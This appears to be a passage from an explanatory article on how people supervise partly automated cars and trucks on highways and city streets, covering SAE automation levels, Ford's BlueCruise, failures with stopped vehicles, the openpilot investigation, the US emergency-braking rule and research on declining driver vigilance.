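# Human supervision of partly automated driving on highways: monitoring, takeover and handover

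## How driving is divided between person and system

In partly automated driving, a car or truck steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for long stretches while a person keeps part of the job. In nearly all cars that offer it, the person has to watch the road throughout and correct the system when it errs. A small number of cars let the person look away until the system signals them to take over, and some trucks drive the highway part of a route alone, with people driving only at the two ends. Highways are easier to automate than other roads because traffic flows one way, lanes are clearly marked, and vehicles join and leave by ramps. The person's remaining work is mostly supervision, with long periods of watching and little to do, and occasionally a few seconds when a great deal depends on how they respond.

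Driving divides into five jobs. The first two, steering and speed control, consist of small, continuous corrections. The third and fourth are watching for hazards (a braking car, a lane that ends, a mattress on the road) and responding to them. The fifth is the fallback, which means taking over when the system fails or meets conditions outside its design. Engineers call the first four jobs the dynamic driving task.

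The usual way of dividing these jobs comes from SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Levels 2, 3 and 4 the system both steers and controls speed, but only in certain conditions.

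| Job | Level 2: partial automation | Level 3: conditional automation | Level 4: high automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | System | System | System |
| Speed control | System | System | System |
| Watching for hazards | Driver | System | System |
| Responding to hazards | Driver | System | System |
| Fallback | Driver, without being asked | Person in the driver's seat, when asked | System |

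A system's operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic conditions in which it is designed to work. A Level 4 truck may be limited to one highway in dry weather, while a Level 2 car may steer on almost any road with painted lines. The level indicates who is responsible for monitoring and fallback, but a higher level doesn't necessarily mean that the system can handle more roads.

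Nimonik, a seller of standards, lists SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) as the current edition of J3016. It is dated September 2026 and has 52 pages, up from 41 in the previous edition. The catalogue summary still describes Levels 0 to 5. Most of the evidence on supervised driving predates this edition, and the table uses the roles from the 2021 edition.

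The Level 2 column lists "driver" even though a Level 2 system does respond to some things, such as by slowing down behind a slower car. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, cites the standard's wording that such a system has only a limited ability to detect and respond to events, and cannot recognise some events at all. Nobody can list those events in advance, so the person is responsible for all of the monitoring.

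SAE International assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can pass through several levels in a single trip. It defines the roles of person and system by the system's design, whatever the person actually does, so someone who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver, though a negligent one. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard when a collision appears imminent, falls outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment.

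Drivers also have to distinguish between hands-free driving, in which they may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road, and eyes-off driving, in which they may stop watching too. Permission to stop watching separates Level 3 from Level 2. The law can grant one permission without the other. According to S&P Global (2026), a market analyst, mainland China prohibits hands-free driving both at Level 3 and in advanced Level 2 systems, while the United States never formally prohibited it.

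### One trip at three levels

For example, a commuter might join a highway by an on-ramp, stay on it for an hour, pass through road works, leave by a familiar exit and finish on a city street.

On a commute with a typical Level 2 highway system, the driver merges by hand and switches the system on once the car has settled in a lane. For the next hour, the system keeps the car in its lane and maintains its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver remains responsible for the whole trip, and must watch the system and act whenever it does something wrong or fails to do something necessary. Often there is no warning, because the system cannot warn of a hazard it has not detected. Engineers call this a silent failure. At road works, a closed lane may switch the system off, but a lower speed limit may have no effect on it, so the driver must slow the car. The driver then steers off at the exit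 and drives the city streets by hand. Some newer systems, such as Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, also assist on city streets, and the driver must supervise them there as on the highway.

At Level 3 the commuter also merges by hand, but may then read a book or look at a screen. The standard calls a person in this position the "fallback-ready user". According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a summary of the J3016 roles, this user must be receptive to a takeover request, the system's signal to resume driving, and respond in good time. The user's duties also cover failures in the vehicle itself, so if a tyre bursts, the commuter is supposed to notice and take over even without a request. The commuter therefore cannot sleep. If the road works lie outside the operating domain, the system requests a takeover before reaching them, and the commuter drives through. The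 system makes a second request before the exit, and the commuter drives on the city street.

The Level 4 commuter can sleep because the system either drives through the road works or, if they are outside its domain, brings the car to safety unaided. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the technically equivalent ISO text, contrasts Levels 3 and 4 in a pair of diagrams. In the Level 3 diagram, the person performs the fallback after a failure, and if the person does not, the car resorts to something like stopping in its lane. In the Level 4 diagram, the system itself reaches a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, after a complete power failure. A highway-only system still reaches the end of its domain at the exit, so somebody has to drive the last few miles, or the vehicle has to wait somewhere safe until somebody does.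 Trucks that drive themselves only on the highway therefore need yards beside the road.

### Who starts a transfer, and how much notice there is

Control can return to the person when the driver steps in unasked, by braking or turning the wheel, or when the system requests it. *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving*, iTeh Standards' description of an ISO report for engineers and test designers, calls these driver-initiated and system-initiated transitions. A Level 2 driver has to be capable of both, because a Level 2 system does request help when it detects a problem, such as disappearing lane markings, but the absence of a request does not mean that all is well. The value of a Level 3 feature is that a person may rely on the system to request a takeover when the driving situation becomes too hard for it.

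Transfers also differ in how much notice the driver gets. The time from the takeover request until the vehicle reaches the point it cannot handle is called the time budget. Designers can choose it for planned transfers, such as those at exits and mapped road works, because the location is known in advance. The system can announce an exit a minute or even five minutes ahead, so the driver can put down the phone, look around and take the wheel without hurry. When a transfer is unplanned, the time budget depends on the car's speed and on how far ahead the driver or the system can detect the problem. At 80 mph a car covers about 36 metres each second, so debris that comes into view 200 metres ahead leaves less than six seconds to recognise it, alert the driver if the system has seen it, and steer or brake.

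A transfer of control is hardest when it is unplanned and the driver has to start it. Level 2 systems rely on the driver to do this, even though the driver may have had nothing to do for the past forty minutes.

### Ford's BlueCruise as fitted in 2022

BlueCruise, as Ford fitted it to the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, an electric sport utility vehicle, is one of the best-documented partial systems because the NTSB examined it in detail after two fatal crashes. It combines two older features. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a set distance from the car in front, and lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The system uses five radars, a camera behind the windscreen that detects lane lines and objects, detailed maps from an outside supplier, a sensor that measures force on the steering wheel, and a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's eyes and head.

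The system has two modes. The hands-required mode works on any road with suitable lanes and markings, up to a set speed of 113 mph. The hands-free mode works only up to 80 mph and only on what Ford calls Blue Zones, which are mapped highways that have entry and exit ramps and whose lanes and curves meet certain limits. If the driver presses the accelerator and goes past 80 mph, the system switches to the hands-required mode. To turn on either mode, the driver must have a hand on the wheel and eyes on the road, and the car must be centred between two visible lane lines. After that, the hands-free mode uses only the camera to check that the driver is paying attention, and gives a first alert when the driver has looked away for more than five continuous seconds.

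A driver can turn off automatic emergency braking after starting the car and still use Ford's BlueCruise. An optional version of the cruise control reads speed limits and accepts settings up to 20 mph above them, but BlueCruise does not require it. Lower speed limits at road works do not end the hands-free mode, although narrowed or closed lanes usually do. Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid braking for signs and bridges.

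The division of work can change several times within minutes. In February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in San Antonio went several times between manual driving, cruise control alone and BlueCruise in about ten minutes, according to data Ford received from the car. Twice it dropped from hands-free to hands-required mode and prompted the driver to take the wheel, and both times the driver did so within two seconds. This was minutes before one of the crashes. A driver on such a trip has to watch the traffic and also keep track of which mode is on from icons on the instrument panel.

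### How common the equipment is

The best US count comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a data-sharing body of carmakers and the federal road-safety regulator. Its *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) covers nine large makers with about 80% of the market, but not Tesla. Of the 2023 model-year vehicles these makers had built by the end of July, 54% had lane centring, up from under 1% in 2015, and 68% had adaptive cruise control.

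A Level 2 system must control steering and speed at the same time. PARTS calls this combined feature active driving assistance and found it in only 34% of the same vehicles. The makers classified their own cars and no one applied a performance test, so the division between the 54% and the 34% is somewhat imprecise. The 34% is still the right figure for the share of new cars whose drivers must supervise the system.

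Adaptive cruise control with lane centring is far more common among new models than among cars on the road. According to *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), by the Highway Loss Data Institute, a US insurance research body, it was standard on 23% of 2023 model lines and optional on another 31%, but only about 5% of registered vehicles had it that year. The National Safety Council, citing the institute's 2025 update, gives a forecast of 24% by 2029. The change is slow because the average American car is 12.8 years old.

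The analyst firm Berg Insight estimates that 35.6% of new cars sold worldwide in 2025 met Level 2 and expects the share to reach 57.3% in 2031, according to Computer Weekly's *Road to higher vehicle automation accelerates*. About eight million of the cars sold in 2025, or 9.2%, had "Level 2+", a loose industry term for more capable supervised systems that is not an SAE level.

Figures from China show how loosely the label is used. ChinaEVHome's *L2+ ADAS in 87.4% of China’s New Energy Passenger Cars in Jan-April* (2026) cites a trade association that found Level 2-plus functions in 87.4% of the country's new electric and plug-in cars in early 2026. China sells well over a million such cars a month, so this share would exceed Berg's worldwide total within a year, even after generously deducting exports. The association is probably also counting ordinary Level 2 systems. Either way, supervised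 systems are now normal equipment in the largest market for electric cars, including on models that cost less than about $24,000.

The main supervised systems on sale in late 2026 include Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Nissan's ProPilot 2.0 and 2.1, Toyota's Teammate Advanced Drive, Hyundai's Highway Driving Assist 2 and Volkswagen's Travel Assist. BMW's Motorway Assistant allows hands-free driving up to 130 km/h and lets the driver confirm a lane change with a glance. Rivian, BYD, Geely, NIO and XPeng also sell supervised systems. Tesla's product is Level 2 despite its name, and ISO/SAE International advises against using the term "self-driving". Eyes-off systems have become rarer. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 feature from the revised 7 Series this year, and expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class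 and EQS.

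## Situations the system leaves to the driver, on the highway and in the city

The clearest case of a silent failure is a partly automated car not responding to a vehicle stopped in a highway lane. On a straight road, a driver looking ahead can see the stopped vehicle from hundreds of metres away, but the car may still hit it at full speed while the instrument panel shows normal operation. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 happened this way.

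The software can detect and report missing lane lines, but it may not recognize a stopped vehicle as a hazard. Either the sensors don't distinguish the vehicle from the background, or the software discards the detection as probably harmless. In both cases the system treats the lane as clear, so it gives no alert.

### Why cruise control ignores some stopped vehicles

Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control disregards vehicles it has never detected moving, partly because of a radar weakness described in the NTSB report. Radar measures the speed of moving objects very well but is much weaker with stationary ones. A stopped car approaches at the same rate as a road sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment, and any of these can produce a reflection that resembles a vehicle in the lane. Errors become more likely with distance, and a fast car has to start slowing while the object is still far away. Ford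 told investigators that it balances the risk of false detections against needless braking and believes the rest of the industry does the same.

"Stationary" here describes a vehicle that the sensors have not detected moving. The cruise control slows for a car that brakes to a halt within sensor range, but a car that broke down ten minutes earlier counts as stationary. A driver who has watched the system stop smoothly behind a queue a dozen times has good evidence about the first case but none about the second, and the two look alike through the windscreen. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but does not mention the 65 mph limit.

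Below 65 mph the restriction no longer applies, but the car still slows only if the sensors identify the object as a hazard with enough certainty, and it may not slow during a sudden lane change. The system therefore helps least with stopped vehicles at high speeds, when the driver has less time to react.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

Software that decides from uncertain evidence can miss a real hazard or brake for something harmless. With a given set of sensors, designers can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Lowering the threshold for braking, for example, leads to fewer misses but more false alarms. Better sensors can reduce both errors.

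On highways, stopped vehicles are so rare compared with harmless stationary objects that even software that seldom makes mistakes can brake more often for harmless objects than for stopped vehicles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car passes 1,000 signs, barriers and bridges an hour and meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once in 1,000 hours. Software that misjudges one harmless object in 100,000 would brake unnecessarily ten times for every stopped vehicle it meets.

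Those ten false alarms are dangerous too, because drivers behind do not expect a car to brake hard on an open road. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that had stopped completely on freeways before the impacts, reportedly with Tesla's basic partial automation system on. Whatever made them stop, a car stopped in a live lane is an obstacle for the traffic behind it.

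Ford sets a lower threshold for collision warnings than for automatic emergency braking. Radar alone can trigger a warning, at least for moving objects, because a mistaken warning does little harm. Braking requires high confidence from radar and camera combined, which engineers call sensor fusion. This prevents many false alarms, because a bridge that causes a false radar detection seldom looks like a car on camera. It also means that one weak sensor can prevent braking, and cameras are weaker at night. In one of the 2024 crashes, the combined sensors registered the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, the camera system never classified it as a threat, and the Ford did not brake.

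Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to identify a stationary vehicle with enough confidence at high speed in the dark. Yet the owner's manual gives the car's top speed as the upper limit for detecting vehicles, including stationary ones. Drivers would have learned little more from the safety ratings. The Ford did well in the emergency braking tests of both the US government's rating programme and Euro NCAP, its European counterpart. But when Ford built these cars, the US programme tested braking for a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph, and Euro NCAP tested it at up to about 50 mph.

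### When the car ahead swerves away

Traffic can hide a stopped vehicle until very late. In what test engineers call a cut-out, the car that cruise control has been following swerves into the next lane and reveals a stationary vehicle. The driver in front may have seen it from far away but moved over at the last moment, leaving the driver behind little distance to react. Cruise control can make this worse, because it accelerates to its set speed when the lane ahead is clear. If the software disregards the stopped vehicle, the car may speed up towards it.

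As an example, take a car travelling at 74.7 mph, or 33.4 metres per second, when the car ahead swerves and reveals a stopped vehicle 150 metres away. (A Ford was going at this speed in the San Antonio crash of 2024, but no car ahead hid the stopped vehicle there, and the road gave about 12 seconds of clear view.) Without braking, the car covers the 150 metres in 4.5 seconds. The driver can't spend all of that time noticing and deciding, because the car also needs room to stop. The braking distance *d* depends on the speed *v* and the deceleration *a*:

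*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

At 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the braking distance is 33.4² / 14, or about 80 metres. That leaves 70 metres, which the car covers in about 2.1 seconds. In that time the driver must look up if they were looking elsewhere, realise that the vehicle ahead isn't moving, and get a foot on the brake.

It can be hard for a driver to tell that a vehicle ahead has stopped. On an open road at night, the main clue is that the vehicle's image grows as the driver approaches. At 150 metres, the image of a car 1.8 metres wide grows by only about 0.15 degrees a second, so at first a stopped car looks much like one travelling ahead at a normal speed.

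Small delays in braking make a large difference. If the driver starts braking after 2.5 seconds instead of 2.1, the car hits at about 30 mph, and after 3 seconds it hits at about 46 mph. Speed also matters more than drivers tend to assume, because a faster car reaches the hazard sooner and needs more road to stop. The following table uses the same 150 metres and the same braking.

| Speed | Time to reach the stopped vehicle | Braking distance | Time left to begin braking |
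|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 7.5 s | 29 m | 6.0 s |
| 62 mph | 5.4 s | 55 m | 3.4 s |
| 74.7 mph | 4.5 s | 80 m | 2.1 s |
| 80 mph (BlueCruise hands-free limit) | 4.2 s | 91 m | 1.6 s |
| 113 mph (BlueCruise hands-required limit) | 3.0 s | 182 m | None; the car cannot stop in time |

Steering around the stopped vehicle can take less distance than stopping, if the next lane is empty and the driver knows it. A driver who has been watching the mirrors may know this, but one who has just looked up from a screen probably doesn't.

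Euro NCAP tests cut-outs, revealing the second vehicle when it is two or three seconds away. According to the NTSB, however, these tests go no higher than 56 mph and the revealed vehicle is moving, so they do not cover the highway case above.

### The openpilot investigation

Stopped vehicles are also a problem for equipment that owners add to their cars. Comma.ai, a startup, sells a device that runs openpilot, open-source software that operates a car's existing cruise control and lane centring. On 21 September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, covering an estimated 30,000 devices.

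Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that NHTSA lists five crashes in which cars with openpilot hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four of the five injured 11 others. NHTSA has confirmed that the device was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", so it may not have been engaged in all five. Based on early data, the agency thinks openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

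One of the fatal crashes happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. According to police, as reported in *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty, marked police car that was standing in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another crash. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota appears to have been running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers. This makes blame harder to assign, because some modified versions bypass safety limits in the official software.

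According to the company's website, stationary vehicles in the lane can impair the cruise control, and openpilot limits how hard it can brake. The braking limit would matter even if detection worked perfectly. At a limit of 3.5 m/s², for example, a car travelling at 74.7 mph would need about 159 metres to stop, more than the whole distance in the cut-out example.

NHTSA's file also quotes Comma.ai's advertising, including a promise that the software "can drive for hours without intervention". This may well be true, but a few hours without intervention are weak evidence about a hazard a driver might meet once in a thousand hours. The company, like the carmakers, tells drivers to stay alert and ready to take over at all times.

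### What the new US braking standard requires

A new federal standard will require automatic emergency braking at highway speeds higher than those used in the older rating tests. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a May 2024 final rule, created Standard No. 127 for new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. When a collision is imminent, the vehicle must warn the driver and brake by itself, at speeds up to 90.1 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45.4 mph for a pedestrian.

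In track tests, the car must not touch the vehicle ahead, even a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. The 2023 proposal for the rule set a maximum of 62 mph for tests in which the driver also brakes and 50 mph for tests in which the driver does nothing. The 50 mph maximum is more relevant to a driver who has stopped paying attention.

The rule also includes false-alarm tests, in which the car must not brake hard without cause. It bans any control whose only purpose is to switch off emergency braking, except for law enforcement. Ford's 2022 arrangement, which lets a driver disable emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise, would therefore no longer be possible.

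Between 62 and 90 mph, the rule requires the car to brake but not to lose any particular amount of speed. The NTSB calculated that a car doing 62 mph that brakes at 1 g, the most that tyres usually manage on dry road, must start braking at least 146 feet (about 45 metres) before a stopped vehicle to avoid hitting it. A car doing 74 mph that started braking at the same point would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. Citing an analysis of US crash data, the NTSB puts the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. Braking can therefore save lives even when it starts too late to prevent a crash. The NTSB still calls the benefit speculative, because the rule doesn't require a car at 74 mph to start braking that early.

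A large share of the deaths occur within this gap. NHTSA found that in 2019, 38% of fatal rear-end crashes in which a car or light truck struck the vehicle ahead happened on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or more. The agency expected the standard to save at least 362 lives a year across the whole range of speeds.

Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, as announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the headline, the extension is not yet final, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's formal publication to comment. Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that cars still could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light, and the agency's administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as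 expected". In 2024 NHTSA had estimated that better software would be enough for most vehicles and that only about 5% would need an extra radar.

Safety campaigners object to the proposal, which the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls an "unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The main trade association of carmakers opposes the rule itself and sued in January 2025, but the court has put that case on hold (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

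### Work zones, lane markings, weather, emergency scenes and exits

A stopped vehicle is difficult for a highway system partly because no map shows it. Maps show some of the system's other limits but not all. How much notice the driver gets depends largely on whether the information comes from a map or from the car's sensors. A map can cover the road many kilometres ahead but may be out of date, while the sensors give current information but reach a few hundred metres at most.

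Exits are the easiest case, because a system with a detailed map can announce them well in advance. A system without a map has to rely on its camera, which may detect nothing unusual until the ramp begins to curve.

Work zones can appear overnight, and a map includes one only if somebody has updated it. In the work zone where one of the 2024 crashes happened, the Ford's map still had the normal limit of 55 mph, although signs showed 45. Ford's speed-limit feature uses the camera's reading when it differs from the map's, so a car using that feature should have registered the lower limit. This driver was going over 70 and was evidently not using it. Sensors are better at detecting physical changes such as narrowed lanes. Where the lanes remain wide enough for hands-free driving, BlueCruise keeps the same cruise settings as on an ordinary stretch and checks on the driver no more often, even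 though workers and barriers may be close to the traffic.

The system can detect faded lane markings because it continuously checks for lines on both sides of the lane, but it can give the driver little notice. A map may contain the position of every lane but not the condition of the paint, so the system detects the problem only when the camera reaches the worn section. The driver may have only a second or two before the car begins to drift, and on a bend the drift starts at once. Markings can also cause a silent failure. If road crews have moved a lane and left traces of the old line, the system may follow the old line without detecting the error and steer the wrong way without prompting the driver.

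The map doesn't help in bad weather, and the sensors may give only partial warning. Software can recognise a camera covered with snow and shut the system down. A gradual loss of range in rain or fog is harder to handle, because the car may keep driving normally while the distance at which it can detect a hazard shrinks. A wet road also lengthens the braking distance. If it allows a deceleration of only 4 m/s² instead of 7, the car in the cut-out example needs 139 metres to stop, and the driver has about 0.3 seconds to begin braking instead of 2.1. The federal braking standard requires emergency braking to work only in the environmental conditions of its track tests, so it won't solve this problem. However, 72% of the fatal rear-end crashes by cars and light trucks in 2019 happened under clear skies.

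An emergency scene combines most of these difficulties. It is too new to be on the map, it often blocks a lane, and the vehicles in it are stationary. Flashing lights, like those on the police car in Louisiana, make the scene obvious to a person who is looking, but they help the system only if its designers have trained it to recognise them and slow down.

### City streets

On a highway, a supervising driver may go an hour without having to correct anything. In a city, paths cross at every junction, oncoming cars turn across the lane, vans double-park, and pedestrians and cyclists share the road. Conflicts are therefore far more frequent, and the driver usually has less warning, because buildings and parked cars hide hazards that would be visible from far away on an open road.

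For example, a car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. The car would reach the pedestrian in 1.5 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 13 metres, which leaves roughly half a second to start braking. The highway driver in the earlier example had four times as long, at more than twice the speed. Half a second is too short for a takeover request to help, and barely long enough for a driver who already has a foot over the brake.

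Collisions between cars are usually less severe at city speeds. In NHTSA's 2019 figures for rear-end crashes by cars and light trucks, there were about 9 fatal crashes per 1,000 injury crashes on roads with limits of 65 mph or more, and about 1.3 on roads with limits of 45 mph or less. But pedestrians have no car body to protect them, and about 70% of those killed that year by the front of a car or light truck died on roads with limits of 45 mph or less.

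Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro and urban systems from Chinese makers such as XPeng now drive door to door on city streets. They follow a navigation route and handle traffic lights, turns and lane changes. All are Level 2 systems, so the driver must be ready to take over at every junction.

Supervising a partly automated car in the city takes a different skill from supervising one on the highway. On a highway the car should nearly always stay in its lane and keep its distance, so a drift towards the barrier is easy to notice. In a city the car is supposed to slow down, stop and turn across lanes, and the driver has to judge as each movement begins whether it is planned or a mistake. Waiting to find out uses up the time needed to correct a mistake. A careful driver will therefore step in early, and will sometimes interrupt a manoeuvre that would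 have gone well.

According to 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026), drivers can use Openpilot on any road, at set speeds up to 90 mph, but it does not recognise traffic lights or stop signs. This limit is serious but predictable, because the driver knows they must respond to every red light themselves. A system that stops correctly at almost every red light is more useful but in one respect harder to supervise, since the driver must catch a rare mistake after hundreds of correct stops.

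The obvious measure of how much work these systems leave to drivers would be how often drivers intervene, in cities and on highways, but the main US reporting rule doesn't provide it. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the preceding 30 seconds, such as those involving a death, an airbag deployment or a trip to hospital. These reports omit cases in which the driver brakes in time to prevent a crash. Carmakers hold some of the missing data. Ford, for instance, records changes of mode and driver alerts once a second in participating cars, but only on its approved highways and for its own evaluation. Even a full count would need careful interpretation, because it would include both interventions that prevented a crash and those made as a precaution.

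Drivers can also override a system that is working properly. In most supervised systems, the driver's input takes priority so that a person can always correct a mistake, but this also lets a driver override the system by mistake. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, July 2026) reports one such case, which NHTSA is also investigating. Under the 30-second rule, a crash can count as a Level 2 crash even if the driver had already taken control, so knowing that a system was on shortly before impact does not establish whether the person or the software was driving at impact.

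## Why attention fades when a person watches a reliable system

A silent failure does no harm if the driver notices it and acts in time, but several human weaknesses make that less likely. People miss more rare signals the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They also check a machine too little when they trust it beyond what it can do, which is called overreliance. A driver who isn't steering may lose track of the surrounding traffic, and over months or years may lose some of the skill needed to take over. In each case the driver reacts late or not at all, but the remedies differ. A rest break may help a tired driver notice failures again, but it won't correct a false belief about what the car can do.

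### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They missed more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later researchers found the same pattern in many other watching tasks. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

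Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on industrial plants, concluded from this research that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens, so monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". The measured declines are less dramatic. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three early laboratories. During sessions of 80 minutes to two hours, detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from roughly 70% to just over 50% in the other two. The watchers still caught most signals at the end, but a driver who missed nearly half of all hazards would not be a safe fallback.

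Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, yet carmakers rely heavily on telling drivers to stay alert. Feedback is hard to provide on a highway. An experimenter can tell volunteers which signals they missed, but a driver who looks away for five seconds usually finds that nothing has happened, and may conclude that looking away is safe.

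Researchers still disagree about what changes during a long watch. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may need more evidence before they respond. In the second case, a driver sees the stopped car but waits to be sure. *The vigilance decrement* adds a third possibility, that people stop attending some of the time by looking away or daydreaming. They then report fewer real signals and raise fewer false alarms, a pattern that is hard to distinguish in the data from the other two explanations. The difference matters for attention alerts because they can bring a driver's eyes back to the road but can't make the driver quicker to act on what they see.

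### Hazard detection during a simulated drive

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the decrement also occurs in a partly automated car. Their volunteers sat in a driving simulator for 40 minutes while the car drove itself. They had to watch for vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions, which the automation could not detect. By the end they were detecting 30% fewer of these hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and they reacted more slowly. They also rated the watching as demanding and stressful, although they had no steering or braking to do.

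The same three researchers then repeated the experiment with 60 drivers, mostly young students, and varied its difficulty. The simulated car travelled at 60 mph through fog and passed a stopped vehicle every two or four seconds. Each vehicle was visible for a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out 1.25 feet into the lane, and the drivers had to press a button when they saw one of these. Detection again fell with time, mainly between the first and second ten minutes. It was worse throughout the drive when the stopped vehicles came more often or appeared unpredictably on either side. Over the whole drive, detection fell by 6% in the easiest version and 20% in the hardest, but that difference could be due to chance.

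The volunteers met a hazard every 38 or 75 seconds, while a highway driver may go months without one, which should make real hazards harder to catch. But a stopped car on a clear highway stays in view for several seconds, which should make it easier to catch. Cabrall et al. (2016) reviewed earlier work and found little overlap between classic vigilance tasks and the tasks in driving experiments. Biondi and colleagues, in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, used a detection task on real roads because nobody had yet shown that such tasks measure vigilance accurately there. The 30% figure is therefore good evidence that detection falls, but it can't reliably tell us how far it falls on a highway.

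Not every long watch produces a decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Some researchers have argued that artificial laboratory displays largely cause the decline, because one group found stable performance when the viewer moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene. The two simulator experiments are evidence against this, since their viewers also moved through such a scene and their performance got worse.

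People also tire when they drive by hand, so the decline in attention matters most if automation makes it steeper. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) compared automated and manual driving. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), that study found that hazard perception did not differ significantly overall, but deteriorated more over the 40 minutes with automation. Compared with driving by hand, automation may therefore reduce vigilance only slightly on a short drive but more on a long one.

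Researchers disagree about what causes the decline, and their explanations imply opposite remedies. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, attribute it to having too little to do on a monotonous highway. If they are right, giving the driver a relevant task might help. Greenlee's group attributes it to overload, meaning that constant watching uses up mental resources faster than the brain restores them, so extra work would make things worse. Their follow-up experiment supports overload, because participants were worse at detection when they had more to inspect. But even in the slow version of the task they had to judge 15 vehicles a minute, so we can learn little from it about a quiet highway at night, where boredom seems the more likely problem.

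### Expecting the car to act

Overreliance can affect a driver who is wide awake. In experiments that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, volunteers did several tasks at once in a simplified flight simulation. Automation monitored for system faults, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, volunteers caught failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied.

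That last result distinguishes overreliance from the vigilance decrement. People with several tasks spend less time checking the ones that seem to be going well, which is sensible up to a point. A driver who supervises a steady system while talking, eating or reading messages is in a similar position. The experiment also suggests that a system with obvious weaknesses may keep its users more alert than one that performs consistently.

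In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied overreliance in a moving car. Their 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation. On a Swedish test track, each supervised a car that followed another at up to 70 km/h (43 mph), steering and keeping its distance almost faultlessly. After half an hour, the car in front swerved round an obstacle, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag. The obstacle had been briefly visible from a bend more than ten seconds earlier, and it came back into view about 60 metres ahead, three seconds away. Hard braking from that speed takes about 27 metres, so drivers had roughly 1.7 seconds to start braking if they were to stop in time. They could also steer into the empty lane beside them.

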